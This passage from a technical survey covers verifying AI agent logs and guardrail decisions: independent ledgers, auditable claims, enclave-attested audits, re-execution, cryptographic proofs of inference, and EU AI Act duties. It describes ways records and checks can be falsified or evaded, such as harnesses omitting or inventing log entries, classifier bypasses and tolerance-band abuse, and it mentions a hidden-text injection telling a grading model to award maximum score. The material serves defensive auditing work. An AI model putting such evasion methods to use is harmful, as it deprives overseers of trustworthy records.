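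Omissions were the hardest to detect. The researchers asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, fewer than the 11 of 14 honest records it called unfaithful. Sonnet did better with invented statements, calling all 14 of those records unfaithful. DeepSeek called 11 of those 14 unfaithful, the same number as for the honest records, so it could not tell the two apart.

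The three models that read the logs also overrated their evidence. They had to mark whether each passage they quoted rested on anything besides the agent's own words, and all three marked passages as having such support too often, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An operator that uses a language model to review its logs may therefore receive a confident report that rests largely on the agent's description of its own work.

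### Comparing the log with a second account

The team's remedy was an independent record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer it works on, so the researchers recorded both with software that the harness did not control. One part logged every request to the model and every reply. The other logged every program the harness started and every file it changed.

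A short script then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Entries that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and entries that appear only in the record were invented or rewritten. In one of the SWE-agent runs, the ledger had four messages and the record had only the last two, so the script found the omission without anyone having to judge how plausible the record looked.

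The most convincing test used 84 runs driven by GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before these runs took place, and the script read each record on its own, as an auditor would. It reported 64 of 66 alterations:

- 29 of 30 omissions
- 16 of 17 rewrites
- all 19 inventions

The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions reported gaps in 15 of them, all tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. To test whether the rules were too lax to flag anything, the team compared 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the script flagged every one.

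Such a comparison needs some tuning for each new harness. Harnesses legitimately write text that never passes through the model, such as a note that a run has ended, and the rules need an exemption for each kind. With each exemption, the script checks less of the record. In an earlier test on 115 clean records, the exemptions the researchers had planned in advance left 37 false alarms. They reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records, which is why the later test with fixed rules matters.

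In another test, a model studied the rules and tried to insert fabrications that would pass. Of its 100 attempts, 35 got past the original rules. A one-line repair stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

A harness can also send the same false information to the model and the log. In a further experiment, altered software told both that failed tests had passed. The ledger's record of model traffic contained the same false result, because that was what the harness had sent. The other half of the ledger records the number a program returns when it finishes, which indicates success or failure. This number contradicted the log in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and it raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

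The harness never sends a run's last tool output back to the model, so the ledger records only its exit number, not its text. One of the two missed alterations was in such an output. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes.

A larger weakness is that the scheme assumes an honest operator, since whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with copies outside the operator's control, held by the company that supplied the model. The copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs matched the ledger exactly. But for two other harnesses, the company returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

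The study covers five coding harnesses, one operator, and tasks of at most seven minutes. None of the records came from a guardrail. Comparison might be easier with a guardrail's log because its format is more regular than a coding agent's, but the study didn't test this. The overhead seems modest. Passing model calls through the logging software added about 1.2 milliseconds to each call. The ledger needed to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because it kept many repeated snapshots.

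### What makes a claim checkable

An independent record is useful only if the auditor knows what to check against it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from statements that companies make about their agents, such as "every action is logged", and argue that such a statement has to be made more specific before anyone can check it. A claim is auditable when the parties have fixed four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

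1. the policy that the actions had to meet, including its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The idea comes from accounting, where a practitioner accepts an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The claim "Our agent is safe" lacks suitable criteria, so a practitioner would not accept an engagement to check it.

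An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The third verdict keeps the auditor from treating a lost file as proof of either a violation or compliance.

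### The email example

Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". It is unclear which policy applies, which months the claim covers and what counts as approval. In the researchers' revised claim, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to have approved a grant beforehand, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

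The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who heard only the original would probably have expected more.

Three programs write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs everything it delivers. The agent's settings also show that it has an approval step, but settings can't establish what happened in March. The auditor then compares the three logs email by email:

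| Email | What the logs contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server recorded a person's approval for the same recipient and file, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no matching grant. | Violated the policy |
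| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account. The agent's signed log has no entry for it, and the server has no matching grant. | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 is enough by itself to contradict the March claim. The person may have clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The logs also can't show what the person understood or intended.

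The auditor should not call the missing grant for tx-31 a violation, because the grant may have been in the part of the log that the firm lost. The auditor should report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

The agent's tamper-evident log passes every check of its hashes and signature, but the fourth email is missing from it. The agent may have sent that email without the log recording it, or someone else may have sent it from the same account. The auditor could have determined which if the gateway had recorded the program that sent each message.

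Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every March delivery to a grant. Zhao and colleagues invented all of these records for teaching and have not tested the method on a real audit.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues also prove that an audited party's own records can never support such a claim by themselves. The proof compares two possible histories.

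Two different cases can produce the same log. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs both. In the second, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The claim "every email had a grant" is true only in the first case.

The auditor's verdict depends only on R(w), the records the auditor reads in world w. If a claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, but R(w₁) = R(w₂), the verdict must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a rule that is never wrong can answer only "undecidable" for those records.

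For any world in which the claim is true, there is another that differs only by one violating action, which the audited party leaves out of its records. The claim is false in the second world, but the party's records are the same in both. A rule that uses only those records can therefore never return "supported".

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't reveal an action that the audited party left out of the log, because they cover only the entries that the party submits. The omitted action changes none of those entries, so all of the checks succeed whether or not it happened. Similarly, if only the audited party records who approved what, the records could be identical even if nobody approved anything.

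The proof assumes that the party can omit an action without affecting any other record the auditor reads, and that the auditor's rule must never be wrong. The second assumption sets a demanding standard, since working auditors accept some risk of error and examine samples, and the proof does not cover sampling. The proof therefore rules out certainty based on a party's own records, but those records may still have value as evidence.

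A "contradicted" verdict also assumes that the independent writers record accurately, that the audited party cannot alter what they write, and that the log of grants is complete for the period. Zhao and colleagues further assume that the party never records an action it did not take, but the aider experiment shows that a harness can do this. The impossibility result holds without this last assumption, because dropping it only adds more worlds that the auditor can't tell apart. The assumption matters more for contradictions, since without it the auditor would want proof from an independent log that the violating action took place. A party rarely has a reason to invent its own violations, but an intruder who wants to discredit it might.

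The first assumption is the one a designer can do something about. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five points an agent has to pass, including model calls and tool calls. Each recorder numbers its entries and keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment, so a missing message leaves a gap in the numbers that the operator cannot close by renumbering. But an action that bypasses the recorders still leaves no gap.

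### Did every response pass the output classifier?

Suppose an operator tells its customers in October that every response in September passed the output classifier. The method also applies to this claim, although Zhao and colleagues do not discuss it.

"Passed" is ambiguous. It could mean that the classifier examined every response, or that every response a customer received had an acceptable score. "Every response" is also unclear if some accounts are exempt, or if the operator screens in stages and the classifier examines only flagged text. With staged screening, the claim is false as stated even if the wrapper works as intended.

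A checkable version might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 12 of the output policy, identified by hashes of the classifier's weights, its text template and the settings file. The service may release text only after this classifier has scored it at 0.50 or below. |
| Scope | All text that the service sent to any account through any route from 1 to 30 September 2026 (UTC), including cached answers, staff accounts and replies that broke off partway |
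| Records and writers | A delivery log from a gateway that an outside company runs and every response must pass; a decision log signed inside an attested enclave that runs the classifier |
| Decision rule | Match each delivery to a decision with the same response hash and request number, the right policy hashes, a score of 0.50 or below, and an earlier time. One delivery that breaks the rule contradicts the claim. Support requires a complete delivery log and a match for every entry. |

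The operator can't be the sole writer of either log. If it wrote the delivery log, it could leave out the responses that skipped the classifier. If it wrote the decision log, it could add an acceptable score for each of them afterwards.

When a model streams its reply, the classifier has to score each piece before the customer receives it. Anthropic's prototype briefly kept streaming after a flag, and a log entry that covered only the finished text would not have shown this fault.

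Suppose the decision log contains the four scores from earlier, 0.12, 0.93, 0.08 and 0.42, and the wrapper blocked the second response. The gateway's log also has four entries, although only three responses should have reached customers. Matching the hashes shows that the fourth delivery has no matching decision. If the decision log is complete for that hour, that delivery contradicts the claim. If the enclave crashed and lost entries, the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true and should report which hour is missing.

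The blocked response rightly has no delivery entry, because the records that should exist depend on what happened in each case. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this point. Before deciding that a record is missing, an auditor needs a list of the records that should exist. The auditor cannot compile that list from the records that arrived, because anything the operator left out would be missing from the list too. For the classifier claim, the auditor has to derive the expected decisions from the delivery log.

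Wu, Zhang and colleagues work for a security company and illustrate the method with constructed cases. They also distinguish three meanings of "there is no record". The auditor's search may have missed the record, for example because it covered only one data centre. The auditor may have established that nothing in the complete collection matches. Or the record may not have arrived by its deadline, even if it turned up later. Only the second justifies reporting a gap in the current evidence.

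Beshane's prototype of the decision log ties each decision to a hash of the exact policy text, stores hashes instead of prompts, and gives the customer a signed receipt. The receipt records whether the entry had been written to disk before the service answered. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry.

On one Apple computer with four worker threads, the median decision took 0.14 milliseconds when the service answered before saving the log entry, and 16 milliseconds when it waited for the disk. Waiting limited the log to about 240 decisions a second, however many workers there were, because the log could take only one entry at a time. A service with 10,000 responses a second would need more than 40 such logs in parallel, or would have to save entries in batches and hold each answer until its batch was on disk.

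The test used a simple text-matching rule, and a real classifier takes much longer to run than these 16 milliseconds. Beshane also states that without an outside witness, the system cannot detect requests that the operator never logged or traffic that bypassed the check.

An auditor who can't match a whole month of traffic can take a sample. If the operator skipped the classifier on 1% of responses, a random sample of 300 deliveries would include at least one of them with probability

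1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If one response in 100,000 bypassed the classifier, the same sample would include a bypassed response only about 0.3% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose routine cost-cutting but is unlikely to catch a rare exception for a favoured account. The sample also has to come from the independent delivery log, because the operator's decision log would contain only responses that the classifier had scored.

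A supported verdict would leave the classifier's accuracy open. A harmful response with a score of 0.30 complies with the policy.

### Who could keep the second record

How independent the keeper has to be depends on who is checking. The mail gateway in the email example belongs to another team in the same firm. That separation is enough for a manager checking on the agent's team, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm gains little from it, because the same executives control both logs.

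**The model's provider** is a natural choice for operators that build on another company's model, and the 708 matching calls show that its copies can be accurate. Those copies contain the model's output, but they don't show whether the operator then ran its own classifier or what it sent to the customer. An operator that developed the model itself has no outside provider.

**The service that receives a tool call** can record what an agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. In the invoice example, the mail service would sign a receipt containing the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. It would then encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log. The operator could not forge the receipt because it doesn't have the mail service's signing key.

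Sello fails if the service colludes with the operator. It also produces no receipt if an agent does harm without calling any participating service. Figuera adds that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, which may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Large customers could perhaps require receipts in their contracts.

Customers receive ordinary text responses, so each customer can keep its own and compare them with the operator's signed decisions without showing the text to anyone new. No single customer sees all of the month's responses, so an auditor would have to collect records from many customers. The operator should also sign each response, because otherwise a customer could invent one and accuse the operator of skipping the check.

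Having anyone else keep the log adds a privacy risk. The ledger in the *Hearsay* experiments contained the full text of every request and reply. For a commercial service, that would create a second archive of customers' private messages, which thieves could steal and courts could demand. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, and that access and retention be limited. For the classifier claim, these fields are a hash of the response, the request number, the time and the policy hashes, along with the score in the decision log.

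Comparing hashes can show that two texts differ, but not whether one was shortened or falsified. One coding harness in the *Hearsay* study shortened long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its record. The researchers could see that the harness had only cut the output because they had both texts. To compare hashes, operators would have to agree with the keeper on exactly which version of a text to hash.

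An auditor also can't check the classifier's score from a hash alone. To allow this check, the operator can keep the encrypted text for a limited time while the outside keeper holds the hashes. The auditor picks entries from the keeper's log, asks the operator for those texts, confirms that the hashes match and reruns the classifier. After the operator deletes the text, the auditor can still match deliveries to decisions but can't rerun the classifier.

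Encrypted records can still reveal patterns of use. In Sello, the public part of each receipt identifies the key of the service that signed it and contains a hash of the agent's access token. Anyone who reads the log could count how often the holder of one token used a particular service, and see when. This may be harmless for a mail service, but for a clinic or a law firm the pattern itself could be confidential.

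## Audit results that can be checked again later

Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of test prompts. That figure probably came from two programs, one that sent the prompts and another, often a classifier or a language model, that judged the answers. As with the guardrails being audited, a customer cannot tell whether these programs ran as described. A customer who reads the report a year later also cannot tell whether someone changed the figure, or whether the tested model is the one now answering customers.

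An auditor can make the result checkable by running the test in a trusted execution environment, keeping the inputs so that someone else can rerun the test, or attaching a mathematical proof of the computation.

### An audit inside an enclave

Auditors and model developers often don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both parties send their material to an enclave that neither can look into:

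1. The auditor agrees on the audit code and the test data with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with the code and data.
4. The enclave runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in either from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
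5. The audit code returns a single result R, such as a percentage.
6. The enclave hashes the model and the audit material, and publishes an attestation that ties these hashes to R in a transparency log.

The last step is needed because attesting a program does not prove what it then computed, as Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI*.

When the developer deploys the model, a new enclave downloads the audit's attestation and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the model into the enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives a response x, with an attestation that covers the model's hash, p, x and R. Someone who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator which model produced it and what score that model had received.

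The printed pseudocode passes the hashes of the model and the audit material to the attestation function but leaves out R, although the paper's text says that the attestation covers it. Someone who controls the machine outside the enclave could then publish a score of 1.4% beside a genuine attestation for an audit whose score was 2.4%. Adding R to the signed data would fix this.

A developer could also repeat the audit and publish only the best run. The attestation from step 2 could help expose this. If every enclave start went into the log, readers would see the starts that never led to a published result.

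### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on an AWS Nitro enclave, which has no GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and rounded its weights to 4 bits each so that it would fit in memory. The enclave ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, the researchers also ran the rounded model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

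| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 100 times slower than the GPU. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this ratio matches the cost of the ordinary processor. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

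The enclave's slowness is a bigger problem than its cost. If all 500 replies to the toxicity prompts reached their 256-token limit, the enclave would take about 19 hours to generate them, while the GPU would take less than 11 minutes. The enclave run would still cost only about $7.

Rounding the weights also makes the audit weaker evidence about the deployed model. An enclave can produce the rounded copy and attest that it came from the full model, but the developer may then deploy the full model and cite the copy's score. In the prototype, the two versions gave toxic responses to 12 and 13 of the 500 prompts. The similar overall rates are reassuring, but the two versions may still refuse different requests.

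### Audits on GPUs

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) removes most of the slowdown by using an NVIDIA H100 GPU in protected mode with Intel's TDX. The full MMLU test on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with PAL\*M's attestation and 7.73 without it, an increase of 2.6%. Both runs used the same protected machine, so this figure doesn't include any slowdown from the protection itself.

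Their evidence includes hashes of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and of the result. The attestation therefore covers the score, which the pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* leaves out.

Large datasets need a different kind of hash. They may not fit in the enclave's memory, and the machine's owner could swap a record on disk after the enclave has hashed the file but before it uses the record. The enclave therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Programs often read records in random order, so the enclave combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. For example, if three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the owner swaps the second record for one with the hash 4, the product becomes 84 and the remainder 7.

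The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime instead of the number 11. It also hashes each record together with its position, so the owner can't substitute a different record at that position. This method raised the MMLU time by 13%, from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes.

Producing a single answer took 43.3 seconds with attestation and 14.5 without, mostly because the system spent 27 seconds hashing inputs and outputs, including a 15-gigabyte model. The researchers call this a 66% overhead because they divide the extra time by the total time with attestation. In a conversation of 50 prompts, hashing took about as long as it did for one answer, and the whole session took only 13% longer.

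An auditor can also link these attestations by comparing the model hashes they contain. An attestation for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) contains the hash of the resulting model, one for an evaluation contains the hash of the tested model, and one for a response contains the hash of the model that answered. If all three match, a user can trace the response back to both the evaluation and the training data.

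### Evidence for one contested judgement

Someone may dispute one of the many decisions an automated judge makes. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a record for such disputes at a funding agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the scoring rules from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their proposals to the model, but an appeals board must be able to check what happened.

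The agency first publishes the hashes of the approved model, rules, prompt template and software in a transparency log. For each proposal, the enclave then signs a bundle containing the output, the time, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the complete model input. The board checks the signature, the measurement and the output's hash in the usual way. It also checks that the hash of the original file matches the proposal the agency received, and that the timestamp comes from a trusted service and is earlier than the complaint.

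The same bundle would work for a judge that labels a model's responses as safe or harmful, with the response replacing the proposal and the definition of harm replacing the scoring rules.

The clean-up is the weakest part of the design. It removes tricks such as white text instructing the model to award the maximum score, but it happens outside the enclave, and none of the board's checks establishes that the cleaned text is faithful to the original. To confirm that, the board would have to repeat the clean-up and compare hashes, unless the agency moved this step into the enclave. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The proposal has no prototype, so its speed and cost are unknown.

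### Running the judge again

Re-execution needs no special hardware. The operator or auditor keeps everything that went into a verdict, and someone later runs the same computation. To repeat a guardrail's verdict, they need at least the following:

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Input | The classifier may have seen a text template or earlier messages that the saved response doesn't contain. |
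| Hash of the weights | Nobody can confirm that the rerun uses the same classifier. |
| Policy | A classifier that reads its rules with each request may have had different rules. |
| Threshold | A score of 0.70 could mean "allow" or "block". |
| Numerical precision | Weights rounded to 4 bits give different scores from 16-bit weights. |
| Random seed | A judge that chooses its words partly at random may write a different verdict. |

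A hash identifies the weights, but the weights can't be recovered from it, so somebody also has to store every version. This is manageable, since a new 15-gigabyte classifier every week would add up to 780 gigabytes a year. Customers' messages are harder to keep because of privacy law.

The six items may still not be enough to reproduce a result. Schnabl and colleagues' settings include a fixed random seed, yet the same rounded model answered 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% of the MMLU questions correctly on three set-ups without a GPU. They attribute the differences to random sampling, but a fixed seed should repeat the random choices, so small differences in the arithmetic may have contributed.

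### When 0.499 becomes 0.501

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a classifier adds one contribution of 0.499 and five of 0.0004, rounding to three significant digits after each step, and a response passes unless its score is above 0.500. The score is 0.499 if the classifier adds the largest contribution first and 0.501 if it adds it last, so the same response passes in one order and fails in the other.

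The first computer starts with the large number. It gets 0.499 + 0.0004 = 0.4994, which rounds back to 0.499. The same thing happens four more times, so the final score is 0.499 and the response passes.

The second computer adds the small numbers first and gets 0.002. It then adds 0.499, which gives 0.501, so the guardrail blocks the response. Both computers use the same input, weights and threshold.

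GPUs divide long sums among many small processors, so the order of addition depends on the hardware and software. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, notes that it can also depend on how many requests the server handles together. The server may therefore score the same message differently when it is busy. If a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, a tiny difference can change one word and then every word after it.

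An auditor can allow for this with a tolerance band, which is a maximum difference between the logged score and the repeated one. With a tolerance of 0.005, the results might look like this:

| Logged score | Repeated score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.412 | 0.410 | Confirmed |
| 0.030 | 0.930 | Contradicted, because rounding cannot explain the difference |
| 0.499 | 0.501 | Undecided, because the scores agree within the tolerance but the verdicts differ |

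The auditor can choose the tolerance by running the same texts on different hardware and under different loads, and measuring how much the scores change. If the tolerance is too wide, an operator could substitute a slightly different classifier without exceeding it.

A dishonest operator could also exploit the band by recording 0.499 for a response that really scored 0.503, and the auditor would have to call the case undecided. To avoid this, the parties can agree that the guardrail blocks anything above 0.495 while the auditor tests against 0.500. An honest operator's released responses would then never score above 0.500 in the rerun, so a score of 0.501 would be a violation. The lower blocking threshold would cause a few more refusals.

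Final scores contain little information, so another approach compares the model's internal values. *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, stores a compact summary of these values that still matches despite small rounding differences. In its developers' own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms on different types of GPU. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token response, and checking it is much faster than generating the response. However, an operator trying to fool the check might find a change that it misses.

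### Getting exactly the same answer

Operators can also remove the rounding differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) does this for training by calculating with extra digits and then rounding. In the example above, two computers that calculate with six digits and then round both get 0.501. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that the two computers could still round it differently, so the first records which way it rounded and the second rounds the same way. The researchers exactly reproduced the training of two small models on three types of GPU.

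Solberg uses whole numbers for the entire model. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so the server's load no longer affects the result. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model and 32 simultaneous requests, this version generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. It took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts, which is most of a guardrail classifier's work.

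Anyone repeating a verdict needs the model's weights, which the developer may want to keep secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the rerun hardware in the same guarded facility so confidential data never leaves it. The main computers do the heavy calculation, and the parties need to trust only small, simple devices for tasks such as hashing.

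Even an exact match shows only what the guardrail would have decided about a response, not whether the guardrail ran before the customer received that response.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model's weights secret. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) argues for such proofs because providers may secretly run a smaller model to save money.

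Checking a result can be easier than calculating it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A server returns table C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), as the product of A and B.

The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 10), and multiplies each table by them:

- B × r = (75, 101), and A × (75, 101) = (277, 629).
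- C × r = (277, 629), so the claim passes.

If the server had claimed 51 instead of 50, C × r would be (277, 639) and the check would fail. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion small multiplications, while the check takes three million. The server must commit to C before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel out.

Real proof systems use more powerful checks of this kind, which cover every step of the model and don't require the checker to have the weights. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights. The system then derives the random numbers from a hash of the committed values, so no checker has to be present during the run and anyone can check the saved proof years later.

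### What a proof costs

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for three versions of GPT-2, an older language model about the size of a small guardrail classifier. The smallest took 104 seconds, the middle one 222 and the largest 526. The text was only 16 tokens long, roughly a dozen words, and the computer used 32 processor threads. These times exclude running the model and checking the proof. According to Solberg, zkGPT needed about 22 seconds for GPT-2, so proving time depends heavily on the proof system and settings.

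Proving a large model's computation has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. If the time falls in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter classifier such as Llama Guard would need about 23 seconds for the same number of tokens, but Solberg did not test one.

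At the measured speed, proving 500 test prompts of 4,096 tokens each, far longer than most safety prompts, would take about 13 hours and cost $32. The proofs would take up about 66 gibibytes, and checking them all on one processor core would take another two and a half hours.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and someone with about 19,000 of them could reconstruct the weights. The proofs therefore suit models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It has generated proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, handling texts of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, each proof covers only one output token, which is a serious limitation for a chat response but may be enough for a judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

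These systems produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model, which behaves a little differently from the original. In Solberg's main test, the two versions ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. An audit of one version would be weaker evidence about the other, so the operator would also have to deploy the whole-number version.

Weaker checks need far less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the values in a run and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model that took an older full-proof system 388 seconds to prove. The client receives about 3.4 megabytes and checks them in 12 milliseconds, but an error outside that path could go unnoticed. *NanoZK* (2026) instead makes a separate full proof for each part of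 a layer. Each proof is only 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes, but even the easier parts took 6.3 seconds to prove in models no wider than the smallest GPT-2.

### Choosing a method and connecting it to the deployed service

| | Enclave | Running it again | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few percent extra on a protected GPU | One more run for each verdict checked, plus storage | About 40 to 50 times the original run in Solberg's tests |
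| Secrecy | Hides the weights and test data if the hardware is sound | The person repeating the run needs the weights and inputs | Zero-knowledge versions hide the weights |
| Delay | About a second to sign, plus hashing | None until someone asks for a check | Seconds to minutes per response |
| What it fails to show | That the hardware maker's protection held | That the guardrail ran at the time | That the operator obeyed the verdict |
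| Is the audited model the deployed one? | Yes, if the serving enclave checks for the same hash | Only for responses that someone reruns | Yes, for responses proved against the same commitment |

For most commercial audits, an enclave with a GPU seems the best choice now, because it is fast and protects both parties' secrets. Keeping the inputs as well would let an auditor rerun a sample on different hardware, which would guard against a flaw in the enclave. Proofs make more sense where a dispute could arise years later and nobody wants to depend on a chip maker's signature.

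None of the methods can make a poor test informative, and checking that the deployed weights match the audited ones doesn't verify the wrapper. In Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, the fixed instructions told the model only to be helpful and respond to the user, and a real service may use very different ones. For the score to apply to the service, the audit has to test the model with the complete wrapper in place. The serving enclave then has to check the hashes of the model and of the wrapper's instructions, classifiers, thresholds and rules.

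Under that arrangement, every change to a threshold or classifier requires a new audit. An operator could reasonably repeat an automated test before each release if it takes eight minutes, as the MMLU run did.

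## What laws, standards and laboratories require

Protecting a wrapper costs money, and customers can rarely tell which operators have paid for it. Outside pressure to protect it comes from binding law, technical standards and promises by the AI laboratories. Together, these texts cover protecting the wrapper from modification, logging, protecting the logs, and outside audit. Few cover all four, and several call for more careful protection of the model's weights than of the checks around them.

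### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, as Zhao and colleagues report.

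The invoice assistant would probably not be high-risk. The same model and wrapper would be if the company used them to sort job applications.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, Article 12 lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match. It has no such list for other systems, so an operator could log a guardrail's verdict without the threshold used to reach it and argue that it had complied.

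Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months can be too short for a dispute. If the system rejects an applicant in January 2028 and she complains in September, the logs may already be gone. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but that could only show her how the wrapper was supposed to work, not whether it ran on her application.

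Article 15 comes closest to protecting the wrapper itself. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. This covers an attacker who gets in through a software package, and may cover a malicious router. It is a poor fit for an operator that raises its own threshold, because the operator is not a third party and can authorise the change. If the change affects compliance and the original assessment did not foresee it, it may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. However, an operator could make many small changes without any one of them counting as a substantial modification.

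None of these articles explicitly requires tamper-evident logs, though a regulator could argue that Article 15's security duty extends to them. Outside audit is also limited, because Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses. Authorities can demand the logs, but only those the provider controls.

### Rules for the largest models

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses those models for a high-risk purpose. These duties are binding, and a provider can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that it meets them.

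The Code's chapter on safety and security deals with wrappers more directly than Article 15 does. It lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, and signatories agree to make their safeguards robust against adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Its security commitments concentrate on unauthorised access to the model and theft of its weights, rather than on acts such as an employee editing a classifier's settings. The Code also provides for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a signatory has looked for a qualified one and found none.

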